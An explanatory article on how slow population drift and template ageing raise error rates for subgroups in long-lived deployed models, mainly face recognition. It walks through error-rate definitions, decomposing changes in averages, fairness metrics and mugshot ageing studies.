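# Gradual population drift and subgroup failure in long-lived deployed models

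## Enrolment, thresholds and how a user population changes

Population drift is a slow change in the people a deployed model serves, or in the data it receives about them. Passport gate software, bank fraud scores and hospital models that predict which patients will soon deteriorate often stay in service for years with little alteration. Meanwhile, travellers grow older, new customers arrive, treatments improve and hospitals change how they record diagnoses. A system's error rate may therefore have changed since launch, and it may have changed more for some users than for others.

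Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from traits such as the face, fingerprint or iris, is a good field for studying population drift. A biometric system keeps a reference record of each person from a known date, and the correct answer to whether a new sample comes from that person stays the same even as the person changes. Biometric testers also have precise terms for errors, and most of these terms apply to other models.

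### From a photograph to a decision

For an automated passport gate, enrolment happens years before the traveller arrives, when the passport office obtains a photograph of the applicant and stores it on the passport's chip. At the gate, a camera takes a second photograph, called the probe. Software finds and aligns the face in each photograph, then passes it through a neural network, a program trained on a large collection of photographs. The network reduces each face to a list of numbers called a template (also an embedding or a feature vector). A second, much simpler program compares the two templates and returns a similarity score. The gate opens if the score is at or above a threshold, which the system's owner chooses as a matter of policy. Otherwise, the traveller tries again or goes to an officer. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, lays out these steps for the US National Institute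 of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of such software.

The reference dates from enrolment, whether a system stores a picture or the template itself. A passport chip holds a picture, so the gate can compute a new template on every visit.

The score is a number on a scale that the developer chooses, not a probability. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that some scales run from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that a threshold value makes sense only for one developer's algorithm, and often only for one version of it.

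To measure errors, testers run two kinds of comparison. A genuine comparison sets a person's new sample against that person's own template, and an impostor comparison sets it against somebody else's. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, count only good-faith attempts as genuine, and their standard impostor makes no effort at disguise: the person simply presents his or her own face against the wrong template. (ISO's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) is the current international standard for such tests.) Two error rates follow, for any threshold T:

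- False match rate: FMR(T) = the share of impostor comparisons that score T or more.
- False non-match rate: FNMR(T) = the share of genuine comparisons that score less than T.

Mansfield and Wayman define both rates for a user drawn at random from the target population. An error rate therefore depends on the users as well as the algorithm, and it can change when the user population changes, even if the code stays the same. The choice of impostors matters too. NIST pairs people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, which is a harder test than random pairing because such people look more alike.

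The rate at which a gate turns people away also differs from its FNMR. Where a system allows three attempts, Mansfield and Wayman count a false rejection only if all three fail. With an FNMR of 10 per cent and independent attempts, that would happen to one traveller in a thousand. But the attempts are not independent for a traveller whose face has changed since enrolment, so trying again helps them much less than it helps someone who blinked.

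### Moving the threshold

Genuine scores are mostly high and impostor scores mostly low, but the two distributions overlap, so no threshold gets every case right. Suppose, for illustration, that impostor scores follow a bell curve centred on 30 and genuine scores one centred on 70, each with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 50 is two standard deviations from either centre, so 2.3 per cent of impostor comparisons score above it and 2.3 per cent of genuine comparisons score below it. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users.

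| Threshold | FMR | FNMR at launch | FNMR after genuine scores fall by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 30.9% |

The last column shows what happens after some years if users' faces have changed enough since their enrolment photographs to lower genuine scores by 5 points on average, while impostor scores have stayed the same. At a threshold of 50, the FNMR nearly triples and the FMR is unchanged. Lowering the threshold to 45 brings the FNMR back to 2.3 per cent but raises the FMR to 6.7 per cent. The higher risk of a false match applies to every account the system protects, including those of people who enrolled last week.

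Rates like these would be too high for any passport gate. An FMR of one in a million is closer to what is used in practice. Apple claims this rate for Face ID, its phone face lock, and Grother, Ngan and Watson use it in *State of the Art in Biometrics* to track one developer's progress. At that FMR, the developer's FNMR fell from 28 per cent in 2017 to less than 0.2 per cent in 2023. Better software moves the two curves further apart, so both error rates can fall together, but the trade-off remains for any one version of the software.

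The two errors also have different causes. A false non-match happens when one person looks different in two pictures, and Grother and colleagues list ageing, injury, cosmetics and bad photography among the reasons. A false match happens when two people look alike to the software, which can occur even with excellent photographs. False match rates can differ between demographic groups by far more than false non-match rates do. The same threshold applies to everyone, and NIST points out that a system usually cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the picture.

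### Searching a gallery

A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison because the traveller's document supplies a claimed identity. Police searches and some airport boarding systems have no claimed identity, so they compare the probe with every template in a gallery, the set of enrolled people. This is called one-to-many identification.

The error rates are therefore defined differently. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that do not return the right person at or above the threshold. Some police searches use no threshold, and the software instead returns a ranked list of the closest candidates for a human reviewer to decide on. An unattended boarding gate needs a threshold because it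 has no reviewer.

A search of a large gallery gives a false match many chances to occur. If the comparisons were independent, a search through N templates would produce at least one false match with probability

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With an FMR of one in a million, the chance of at least one false match in a search is about 10 per cent for a gallery of 100,000 people and 63 per cent for a gallery of a million. The formula is only a guide. Grother and colleagues note that some one-to-many algorithms hold their false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows, but many behave like repeated one-to-one comparisons. With the second kind, false alarms will increase each year as enrolments accumulate, even if the threshold stays the same and nobody ages.

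### The same outline without the photographs

Most of the other models discussed in the literature on drift have a similar structure. The model turns a person's recorded features, x, into a score, f(x), and the organisation acts when the score reaches a cut-off. The right answer is y. In a card-fraud model, x might hold the amount, place and time of a purchase, and y is whether the purchase was fraudulent. In face verification, x is the pair of photographs and y is whether they show the same person.

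The distribution of the data factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how common cases with features x are and p(y|x) is how often y is the right answer for those cases. Either factor can change between the training data, with distribution p, and the data in service, with distribution q. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the usual definitions, in which covariate shift means that q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x), and concept shift means that q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x) while q(x) = p(x).

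The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. It was right 70 per cent of the time there and 61 per cent in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the kinds of people whose employment the model already predicted poorly, in which case reweighting the West Virginian data could help. Or people with the same recorded features might have different chances of having a job in the two states, in which case new data from Maryland may be needed. To distinguish these explanations, the method compares the model's errors in both states for people with the same recorded features, x, which isolates the change in p(y|x). This works only for kinds of people found in both states. The same calculation can compare one place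 at two dates.

Writers disagree about how much "population drift" covers. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) treats it as another name for covariate shift. Hofer, Krempl and colleagues, who work on credit scoring, trace the term in *Models for Drift Adaptive Scoring* to a 1999 paper by Kelly and others, and apply it to changes in p(x), p(y), p(y|x) or the joint distribution. The term is also a keyword of *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, in which Hand argued that comparisons of classifiers often ignore important aspects of real problems. The broader sense is more useful for a long-lived system, because its operator rarely knows in advance which part of the distribution will change.

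### Four slow changes

People look less like their stored photo as they age. Countries mostly issue passports for five or ten years, so a traveller near the end of that period is up to ten years older than in the photo on the chip. Genuine scores therefore fall even when nobody joins or leaves the population. A rise in errors within a group, for this or any other reason, is within-group decay.

A population can also change through mix shift, in which the proportions of its groups change but the people within each group stay the same. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives the example of a country where rising life expectancy changes the age distribution. A hospital model there gradually serves more old patients. If the population is written as p(x) = Σ w_g p(x|g), the group weights w_g change while each p(x|g) stays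 the same. Each group's error rate also stays the same, but the overall rate moves towards that of the growing group.

In a third case, called outcome shift, the features x keep their frequency but the probability of the outcome given those features, p(y|x), changes. Adams, in *Temporally Adaptive Classification in Consumer Banking Applications*, describes fraud that comes to resemble legitimate use. Suppose a small weekday payment in a supermarket carried almost no risk when the bank trained its model. Once thieves start making these payments, such a payment is more likely to be fraudulent, but the model still gives it the old score and it goes through.

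Finally, the cameras or the record-keeping may change while the people do not. When new diagnosis codes were introduced during the coronavirus pandemic, models trained on older code data lost accuracy, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* found that intensive-care records differed before and after an earlier change of code system, both for patients who survived and for those who died. Unlike a switch to new codes, the ageing of a camera's lamps is gradual. *IREX VI*, a NIST study of iris recognition over time by Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov, names it as one way recognition can deteriorate without any change in the eye.

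*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different kinds of shift occur together more often than not. For example, a new electronic record system may well arrive along with new patients and new treatments.

A single change can count as covariate shift or concept shift depending on what x is, so the features must be specified before the change can be classified. Suppose users' faces age. If x is the pair of photographs, only p(x) changes, because pairs taken many years apart become more common but whether a given pair shows the same person stays the same. If x is the similarity score, p(y|x) changes, because a middling score that used to come mostly from impostors now comes more often from rightful users. Cai and colleagues allow for this by letting the analyst replace x with any summary of the features.

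### Age and ageing

Ageing, in the biometric sense, concerns the time since enrolment rather than how old someone is. If two people enrolled ten years ago, one at 12 and the other at 32, the younger one's face has changed far more since then. If two people are both 32 today, but one enrolled last month and the other ten years ago, the second person's template is much older.

Template ageing is the rise in recognition errors as time passes after enrolment. Mansfield and Wayman's definition included errors caused by changes in the body, in how the person presents it and in the sensor. Tabassi and colleagues found this too broad and restricted ageing to irreversible changes in the anatomy, since a pupil that happens to be wider in the second picture can raise the error rate without any ageing.

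Separating the effect of a person's age from that of ageing, the time since enrolment, takes a deliberately designed test. Grother and colleagues report a test with a gallery of 1.6 million and 3.8 million searches, balanced by sex, age group and years elapsed, so that they could measure miss rates separately by age at enrolment and by time since enrolment. Both mattered, and teenagers fared worst. Even in a balanced test, the effects cannot be fully separated, because age at the time of the search equals age at enrolment plus the years elapsed, so any two of these determine the third. Records from a running system are harder to interpret because they are not balanced. If older users also tend to have older templates, either could explain a high error rate among them. Tabassi and colleagues add that the speed of ageing may itself depend on age.

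### Parts with different dates

Long service matters because the parts of a system are fixed at different times. A passport gate that opened in 2020, for example, might use a model trained on photographs taken up to 2018 and a threshold that the owner set in 2020 after a trial with volunteers. A traveller who arrives in 2026 may carry a photograph from 2016 or from the previous month. The training data and threshold are the same for all travellers, but the age of the reference photograph varies. A new passport therefore updates one traveller's reference without changing the threshold, while a new threshold affects every traveller, however old their photograph.

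Replacing the software is a larger step because templates from one algorithm generally don't work with another. The operator has to recompute them from the stored photographs and set a new threshold, since the new algorithm uses a different score scale. A new template made from a 2016 photograph still doesn't account for how the person's face has changed since then.

Newer software may match an aged face better. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 fail to match them, one with a score so low that nearly half of all impostor comparisons would reach it. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 strongly match the same photographs, with scores that fewer than one impostor comparison in two million would reach. Grother therefore lists continued use of an old algorithm as a risk in its own right, and names long-term ageing and children among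 the remaining sources of error in current algorithms.

Adams describes how banks commonly handle loan and card-fraud models. They train the classifier on a fixed amount of recent data, then keep it in service until a suitable performance measure suggests that it has degraded.

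## How an average conceals a failing group

A deployed model's overall error rate is an average in which each group of users counts in proportion to how often it appears. If group g makes a share w_g of all attempts and has an error rate e_g, the overall rate is

E = Σ w_g e_g.

Suppose a passport gate serves two groups of rightful travellers, so every error is a false non-match. Group A makes 95 per cent of the attempts, with an error rate of 1.0 per cent. Group B makes the other 5 per cent, with an error rate of 2.0 per cent. The overall rate is 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 1.05 per cent. A few years later, better lighting has cut group A's error rate to 0.6 per cent, but the faces of travellers in group B have changed a good deal since enrolment, and that group's error rate has risen to 10 per cent. The overall rate is now 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.07 per cent.

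The gate now makes 1,070 errors in 100,000 attempts, up from 1,050. A count of that size varies by about 30 through chance alone, so an increase of 20 gives the operator no reason to look further. But B's errors have risen from 100 to 500 and now make up nearly half of the total.

A slight improvement in a large group can offset a small group's decline. A fall of 0.42 percentage points in A's rate would cancel B's rise of 8 points. If B made only 1 per cent of the attempts, a fall of 0.08 points would be enough.

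The average error rate can also rise when each traveller's chance of rejection stays the same. If A's error rate stays at 1 per cent and B's at 10 per cent while B grows from 5 to 15 per cent of users, the overall rate rises from 1.45 to 2.35 per cent. An operator might blame the software or the cameras, but the rate rose because a larger share of travellers now belong to B, the group that the gate always served badly.

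### Splitting a change into its parts

With the error rates of each group at two dates, an operator can calculate how much of a change comes from mix shift and how much from changes within groups. Write w and e for a group's share and error rate at the first date, and w′ and e′ for the same quantities at the second. For each group,

w′e′ − we = (w′ − w) × (e + e′)/2 + (w + w′)/2 × (e′ − e).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the cross terms cancel. Adding up over all groups gives the change in the overall rate:

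ΔE = Σ (w′ − w) × (e + e′)/2 + Σ (w + w′)/2 × (e′ − e).

The first sum is mix shift, the change in each group's share multiplied by its average error rate. The second is the change within groups, and a positive term in it is within-group decay. Since Evelyn Kitagawa published this split in 1955, demographers have used it to compare measures such as death rates between populations with different age distributions.

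| Case | Overall rate | Mix shift | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A improves from 1.0% to 0.6%, B worsens from 2% to 10% | 1.05% → 1.07% | 0 | +0.02 |
| Rates stay at 1% and 10%, B grows from 5% to 15% of users | 1.45% → 2.35% | +0.90 | 0 |
| Rates change as in the first row, B grows from 5% to 15% | 1.05% → 2.01% | +0.52 | +0.44 |
| A stays at 1%, B worsens from 10% to 20% and shrinks from 5% to 2% | 1.45% → 1.38% | −0.42 | +0.35 |

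The last row shows what could plausibly happen in a real service. People whom a gate keeps rejecting may give up and queue for an officer, which reduces their share of the attempts. The overall rate then improves partly because the worst-served users have stopped using the gate.

Even the split can conceal a failing group if the operator looks only at the two sums. In the first row, the within-group total of +0.02 combines +0.40 from B and −0.38 from A, so each group's term needs to stay visible. In the third row, the overall rate would have risen by 0.10 points if only the shares had changed, and by 0.02 if only the error rates had changed. The remaining 0.84 points arose because B both grew and worsened. The formula divides this joint effect evenly between the two columns, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't establish what caused the rise.

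The result also depends on how the operator defines the groups. A gate might wrongly reject 2 per cent of travellers whose photograph is less than five years old and 6 per cent of those with older photographs. The share of older photographs then grows from 20 to 50 per cent among both men and women. An operator who groups travellers by sex will find that performance has decayed in both groups, with wrongful rejections rising from 2.8 to 4.0 per cent. An operator who groups them by age of photograph will attribute the whole rise to mix shift, since neither group's rate has changed. Both calculations are correct, but the second is more useful because it identifies what has gone out of date. Cai and colleagues apply the same logic when they compare people with the same recorded features in two states, using the features in place of named groups.

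### The same ageing, different errors

Groups' error rates can diverge even if time lowers all their scores equally, because the groups start at different distances from the threshold. In the previous section's bell-curve example, a loss of 5 points raised the FNMR from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent at a threshold of 50. For a second group whose genuine scores centre on 80 instead of 70, the same loss raises the FNMR only from 0.13 to 0.62 per cent, an increase of about half a percentage point compared with more than four for the first group.

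*Review of Demographic Fairness* (2025), a survey of face recognition research, distinguishes differential performance from differential outcomes. Differential performance is a difference between groups' score distributions, regardless of the threshold. A differential outcome is a difference between groups' false match rates or false non-match rates at the threshold the operator has set. A group's scores can fall for years with few errors, and then its errors can rise quickly as the bulk of its scores nears the threshold. An operator who keeps the scores as well as the accept-or-reject decisions can see the decline earlier.

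The test has to apply the threshold that the deployed system will use. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard on demographic differences, recommends one threshold for all groups. Some researchers instead choose the best threshold for each group and compare the resulting accuracies. The paper reports those figures only for comparison with older work, and discourages their further use because they make a system look fairer than it is.

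### Smaller groups inside the groups

Breaking an average down by sex or by age produces more averages, each of which can also conceal a failing group. Suppose half of a gate's users are women and a tenth of each sex is over 60. The error rate is 10 per cent for women over 60 and 1 per cent for everyone else. A breakdown by sex shows 1.9 per cent for women and 1.0 per cent for men, and a breakdown by age shows 5.5 per cent for the over-60s. The 10 per cent figure appears only when the operator breaks the errors down by sex and age together.

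Real systems show this pattern. *Review of Demographic Fairness* cites work by Sarridis and colleagues, who found disproportionately many errors of both kinds for African women over 60 compared with Caucasians. It also cites research in which patterns found for single attributes often shrank or reversed when researchers combined several attributes. That may be one reason findings on age are so inconsistent. Some studies report worse recognition for the young or the old, while Albiero and colleagues found no simple trend.

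Crossing attributes only works for attributes that somebody has recorded. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon, Carneiro and colleagues (2020) used the term hidden stratification for failures in groups that the labels do not distinguish. In one example, a model detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube that treats a collapsed lung, which is visible on the X-ray. The chance that the model would score a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model was weakest on untreated patients, for whom detection matters most, and the researchers could discover this only by going back to the images and labelling the drains themselves.

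Face recognition has unrecorded groups too, and they can help explain accuracy gaps between recorded ones. According to *Review of Demographic Fairness*, Kurz and colleagues found that the gap between men and women vanished when they compared people with the same facial attributes. Bhatta and colleagues nearly eliminated it by balancing their test data for how much of the face the hair covered. Hairstyles, beards and make-up change with fashion. If they account for much of the gap between the sexes, it could widen or close over a system's lifetime even if the software and the proportion of women among its users stayed the same.

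### Goats

Errors can concentrate even further, in particular individuals. An FNMR of 10 per cent could mean that every traveller fails one attempt in ten, or that one traveller in ten always fails. In the first case, a second and third try let nearly everyone through, as in the previous section's example. In the second case, retries help nobody, and the gate turns away the same hundred travellers in a thousand on every trip.

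Doddington, Liggett, Martin and colleagues (1998) studied this in speaker recognition, using results from that year's NIST evaluation. Their paper, *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, sorts speakers into four classes:

- Sheep are the majority, whom systems recognise reasonably well.
- Goats are hard to recognise as themselves, and account for a disproportionate share of false rejections.
- Lambs are easy to imitate, so other speakers' voices often pass for theirs.
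- Wolves are good at passing for other speakers.

Lambs and wolves both raise the number of false acceptances, lambs as the enrolled speaker and wolves as the impostor. Neither name implies intent, since a wolf may simply have a voice that the software confuses with many others.

Goats, the people a biometric system repeatedly fails to recognise, can be invisible in a demographic table if they are spread evenly across the groups. Someone the system recognised easily in the first year may also become a goat as their voice or face changes from the stored sample. It is therefore useful for an operator to count the people who fail repeatedly as well as measure the share of attempts that fail.

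### What NIST reports instead of a mean

A tester with error rates for dozens of groups still needs some way to compare one algorithm with another. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which presents results from the institute's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, gives several summary figures for each algorithm. For false matches, the groups combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, so there are 50 of them. Take just four groups, with FMRs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 per 100,000:

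- The worst rate is 8 per 100,000.
- The worst-to-best ratio is 8 ÷ 1 = 8.
- The arithmetic mean is (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) ÷ 4 = 3.75, so the worst rate over the arithmetic mean is 2.13.
- The geometric mean is the fourth root of 1 × 2 × 4 × 8, which is 2.83. The worst rate over the geometric mean is also 2.83.

NIST also reports the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is based on the average difference between pairs of groups, relative to the mean. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when one group has all the errors. This version gives 0.51 for these four groups. NIST describes its figure as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, without the halving in Howard and colleagues' formula, so Gini values from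 different sources may not be comparable.

The means in these measures weight every group equally, whatever its share of users, so a mix shift doesn't change them. This is an advantage over the ordinary average, but the measures also have weaknesses when used to track a system over time. The table starts with the same four groups and adds three possible later states.

| FMR per 100,000 in four groups | Worst | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ arithmetic mean | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
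|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 (at launch) | 8 | 8 | 2.13 | 2.83 | 0.51 |
| 1, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.28 | 1.68 | 0.28 |
| 0.1, 2, 4, 8 | 8 | 80 | 2.27 | 5.03 | 0.61 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, two groups now do as badly as the worst group. The worst rate and the worst-to-best ratio stay the same, and the other three figures improve. In the third row, the best-served group's error rate has fallen to a tenth of its earlier value and nobody is worse off, but the worst-to-best ratio has risen from 8 to 80. The last row shows perfect equality because every group now does as badly as the worst one did at launch. Howard and colleagues describe an even more extreme case, a system that classifies every pair of faces as a non-match. All its groups have a false match rate of zero and a false non-match rate of 100 per cent.

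NIST first used worst-to-best ratios in its work on demographic differences. *Review of Demographic Fairness* explains that these ratios can become numerically unstable when error rates span a large range. The denominator is the best group's rate, which is often based on only a few errors. Dividing by the geometric mean of all groups' rates instead reduces this problem. If one group's rate falls tenfold, the worst-to-best ratio can rise tenfold, but the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean rises by a factor of only 1.8 with four groups and 1.05 with 50. Both measures are undefined if any group has no errors, because the denominator is then zero.

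Chance also inflates any measure based on the worst group. Suppose 50 groups all have a true error rate of 1 per cent and a tester observes 1,000 attempts from each. The expected number of errors is ten per group, but there is about an even chance that at least one group will have 18 or more, and the group with the fewest errors will typically have about four. The worst-to-best ratio would be between 4 and 5 even though the system treats everybody alike. *Review of Demographic Fairness* summarises work by Schuckers and colleagues, who proposed statistical tests to separate such chance differences from real ones.

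The choice of groups can also hide a disparity. In one example, Howard and colleagues' Gini coefficient is 0.25 for three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, but falls to zero when the two smaller groups are merged, because both remaining groups have 10 errors. They recommend that testers always state the groups and their sizes. NIST's tables have a similar limitation because their false non-match figures compare only regions of birth. They could not reveal an algorithm that fails older people in every region, although age is where a long-lived system is most likely to have trouble.

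In 2022 NIST published a draft report on how to summarise demographic differences. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the report favoured dividing the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of the groups' rates. Almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 on this measure for false non-match rate (FNMR), but scores for false match rate (FMR) ran from just over 6 to more than 300. One developer, Corsight AI, announced that its FMR was equal for men and women across the Black and white test groups. NIST's table gave the company's algorithm 1.01 for FNMR, almost perfect parity, and 20.63 for FMR. Both FMR results can be true because Corsight's statement covered only some of the groups. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that demographic differences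 persist in the latest results.

### When the measures disagree

Many researchers have tried to combine false matches and false non-matches in a single fairness score. Howard and colleagues examined two of these scores using NIST's results for 126 algorithms, broken down by race and sex. One, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, takes the largest gap in false match rate between any two groups and the largest gap in false non-match rate, multiplies each by a weight and subtracts the total from 1. But false match rates are so much smaller than false non-match rates that they barely affect the score when the weights are equal. False matches contributed half of the typical result only once their weight reached 0.99. More than 95 per cent of the scores lay between 0.9 and 1, so nearly every algorithm looked fair.

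The other score, NIST's Inequity Rate, uses worst-to-best ratios and so avoids the problem of scale, but it has no upper limit and is undefined when a group has zero errors. Howard and colleagues proposed a weighted sum of the two Gini coefficients. They plotted this score against overall FNMR and found nine algorithms that no other algorithm beat on both measures. The one with the lowest overall FNMR, about 0.22 per cent, was also the most unequal of the nine, so a buyer who looked only at the average would have chosen it.

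According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the ISO standard calls for testers to report differences and ratios in false match rates and false non-match rates by group, but does not prescribe a single score. This is difficult for companies that certify products, since a certificate normally needs a pass mark. *Biases evaluation for biometric system certification*, by Sanon, Di Manno and colleagues at the testing company Fime and the GREYC laboratory in Caen, France, addresses this problem.

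Fime has since compared 19 fairness metrics for face recognition under a range of real-world conditions. Its *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* concludes that different metrics can lead to different verdicts, and that the right choice depends on the type of bias. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) cites this work by Fime and academic partners as evidence that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. A separate paper, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), proposes a Fairness Disagreement Index to measure how much the common metrics conflict when applied to the same model.

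When a system has been in service for a long time, a group's decline can look like progress, depending on the metric. In the example of the two groups that both lost 5 points to ageing, the gate went from turning away about one in 44 attempts by the worse-served group to about one in 15, and the gap between the groups' FNMRs grew from 2.1 to 6.1 percentage points. But the ratio of their FNMRs fell from 17 to 11, so an auditor who used the ratio would report that the system had become fairer.

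## Template ageing in faces

Measuring how quickly faces drift from their templates requires dated photographs of the same people over many years. Few volunteers will keep returning for a decade, so most of the evidence comes from organisations that already photograph people repeatedly, mainly police forces and border agencies.

Government photo archives have faults that matter for a study of ageing. Best-Rowden (2016), in *Face Recognition: Role of Aging and Quality Covariates*, a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, tried to use visa photographs from the US State Department. About 5 per cent were duplicates, because some applicants had resubmitted an old photograph, for example at renewal. Software would score such a pair as a near-perfect match between pictures supposedly taken years apart. Best-Rowden used mugshots instead, since the police take a new picture at each arrest,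 but a quick check of these found 134 records that mixed photographs of different people.

### One line per person

Fitting one straight line to every genuine score, plotted against years since enrolment, can give a badly wrong estimate of ageing. Suppose a gate has three scores from each of two travellers, and both travellers' scores fall by one point a year.

| Traveller | Years since enrolment | Scores |
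|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 60, 59, 58 |
| B | 8, 9, 10 | 72, 71, 70 |

A line through all six scores rises by 1.6 points a year only because traveller B's face scores higher than traveller A's and B supplied all the late scores. The rise is not evidence that faces become easier to recognise with time. The same pattern could appear in a real service if people whom the gate keeps rejecting stop using it, because the scores at long intervals would then come mostly from people whose faces are easy to recognise.

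Best-Rowden plots a milder case, using six people from a mugshot archive. The pooled line slopes downwards, but much less steeply than the six individual lines.

Pooling also makes the result look more certain than it is. If someone's enrolment picture is poor, all of that person's later pictures will score low against it for the same reason, but ordinary regression treats each score as independent evidence.

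A mixed-effects model avoids both problems by giving each person a line of their own. For person i and later photograph j,

y_ij = (β₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + b₁ᵢ) × t_ij + ε_ij.

Here y_ij is the score of the later photograph against the enrolment photograph, and t_ij is the number of years between them. The population's line has intercept β₀ and slope β₁. The terms b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ are person i's deviations from these, so a goat, someone who is hard for the system to recognise, would have a strongly negative b₀ᵢ. The last term, ε_ij, covers whatever makes one photograph score above or below the person's line, such as a turned head.

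The model assumes that the personal deviations follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates its width. A person's fitted line stays close to their own data if they have many photographs and moves closer to the population's line if they have only a few. This suits police archives, where some people have five pictures and others have dozens, taken at irregular intervals.

### The Michigan State mugshot studies

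Best-Rowden's larger archive held 147,784 mugshots of 18,007 people whom the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, booked between 1994 and 2010. Each person had at least five pictures spanning at least five years, with an average of eight pictures over 8.5 years. A commercial matcher, software that scores how similar two photographs are, compared each person's later pictures with the earliest one. The matcher was among the three best performers in NIST's 2013 evaluation. Best-Rowden set the thresholds from 11.1 billion comparisons between different people.

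The thesis expresses scores in standard deviations from the average genuine score. The population's trend line starts at 0.67 and falls by 0.136 a year. At an FMR of 0.01 per cent (the studies call this a false accept rate), the threshold is about −1.93. The average person would therefore reach it after (0.67 + 1.93) ÷ 0.136 ≈ 19 years, which is longer than the 16 years the archive spans.

But people differ in where they start and in how fast they decline. The estimated standard deviation is 0.57 for the starting level and 0.053 a year for the slope, which gives these times:

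| Person | Years until the trend reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Average start, average decline | 19 |
| Start two standard deviations lower, average decline | 11 |
| Average start, decline two standard deviations faster | 11 |
| Low start and fast decline | 6 |

An operator who looked only at the average decline would therefore expect trouble to start a decade or more later than it does. Best-Rowden took the region containing 99 per cent of the estimated combinations of starting point and slope, and found that its lowest line reached the threshold after about 5.5 years. For 95 per cent of people, the figure was 7 years. A second archive, with 31,852 mugshots of 5,636 people and another developer's matcher, gave 6.5 and 8.5 years. The thesis summarises the two 99 per cent results as about six years.

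The thesis's 99 per cent refers to people's trend lines, and single photographs scatter widely around those lines. MSUToday (2017), the university's news site, reported it as 99 per cent of face images still being recognisable up to six years later. Across all intervals, 5 per cent of the genuine comparisons in the Pinellas archive failed at this threshold. There were also more extreme scores than a bell curve would predict, probably because of poor pictures and wrongly labelled identities. The intervals are useful for comparing matchers, but they don't mean that 99 in 100 travellers will get through the gate.

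Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain (2017), in *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, repeated the study on the Pinellas archive with a newer matcher from the same company. The trends of 99 per cent of people now stayed above the threshold for 10.5 years, and those of 95 per cent for 12 years, although the slides from their conference talk place the fall to 95 per cent two to three years after the 10.5-year mark. They also tested the new matcher, along with a neural-network matcher that they describe as weaker overall, on 82,450 mugshots of 9,572 people from the Michigan State Police.

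| Matcher and archive | 99% of people, FMR 0.01% | 95% of people, FMR 0.01% | 99% of people, FMR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older matcher, Pinellas | 5.5 years | 7 years | 8.5 years |
| Another developer's matcher, second archive | 6.5 years | 8.5 years | 8 years |
| Newer version of the first matcher, Pinellas | 10.5 years | 12 years | 13 years |
| The same newer version, Michigan | 9.5 years | 12 years | 12.5 years |
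| Neural-network matcher, Michigan | 5.5 years | 9 years | 9.5 years |

The first and third rows concern the same photographs, yet the tolerable interval nearly doubled with the newer matcher. Deb and colleagues cite 6.5 years for the older matcher where the thesis has 5.5, which would make the gain a little smaller. How long a reference photograph lasts therefore depends on the matcher and its threshold as well as on the face. Loosening the threshold to an FMR of 0.1 per cent also adds years, but produces ten times as many false matches.

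The newer matcher's scores fell by 0.143 standard deviations a year, slightly faster than the older version's 0.136, although each figure uses its own matcher's standard deviation. Deb and colleagues suggest that the gain came from better separation between genuine and impostor scores. Genuine scores were higher, and the threshold for an FMR of 0.01 per cent fell from 0.53 to 0.49 on the matcher's own scale. Genuine scores therefore started further above the threshold and took longer to fall to it.

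Groups of adults also differed mostly in their starting scores. With the older matcher on the Pinellas archive, men's scores started 0.40 standard deviations above women's, about as much as scores fall in three years of ageing. Men's scores then fell slightly faster, but not enough to close the gap. On the Michigan archive, sex made the larger difference for one matcher and race for the other. Deb and colleagues think the likely reason is the mix of people in each matcher's training data. If so, replacing a matcher could change which group fails first.

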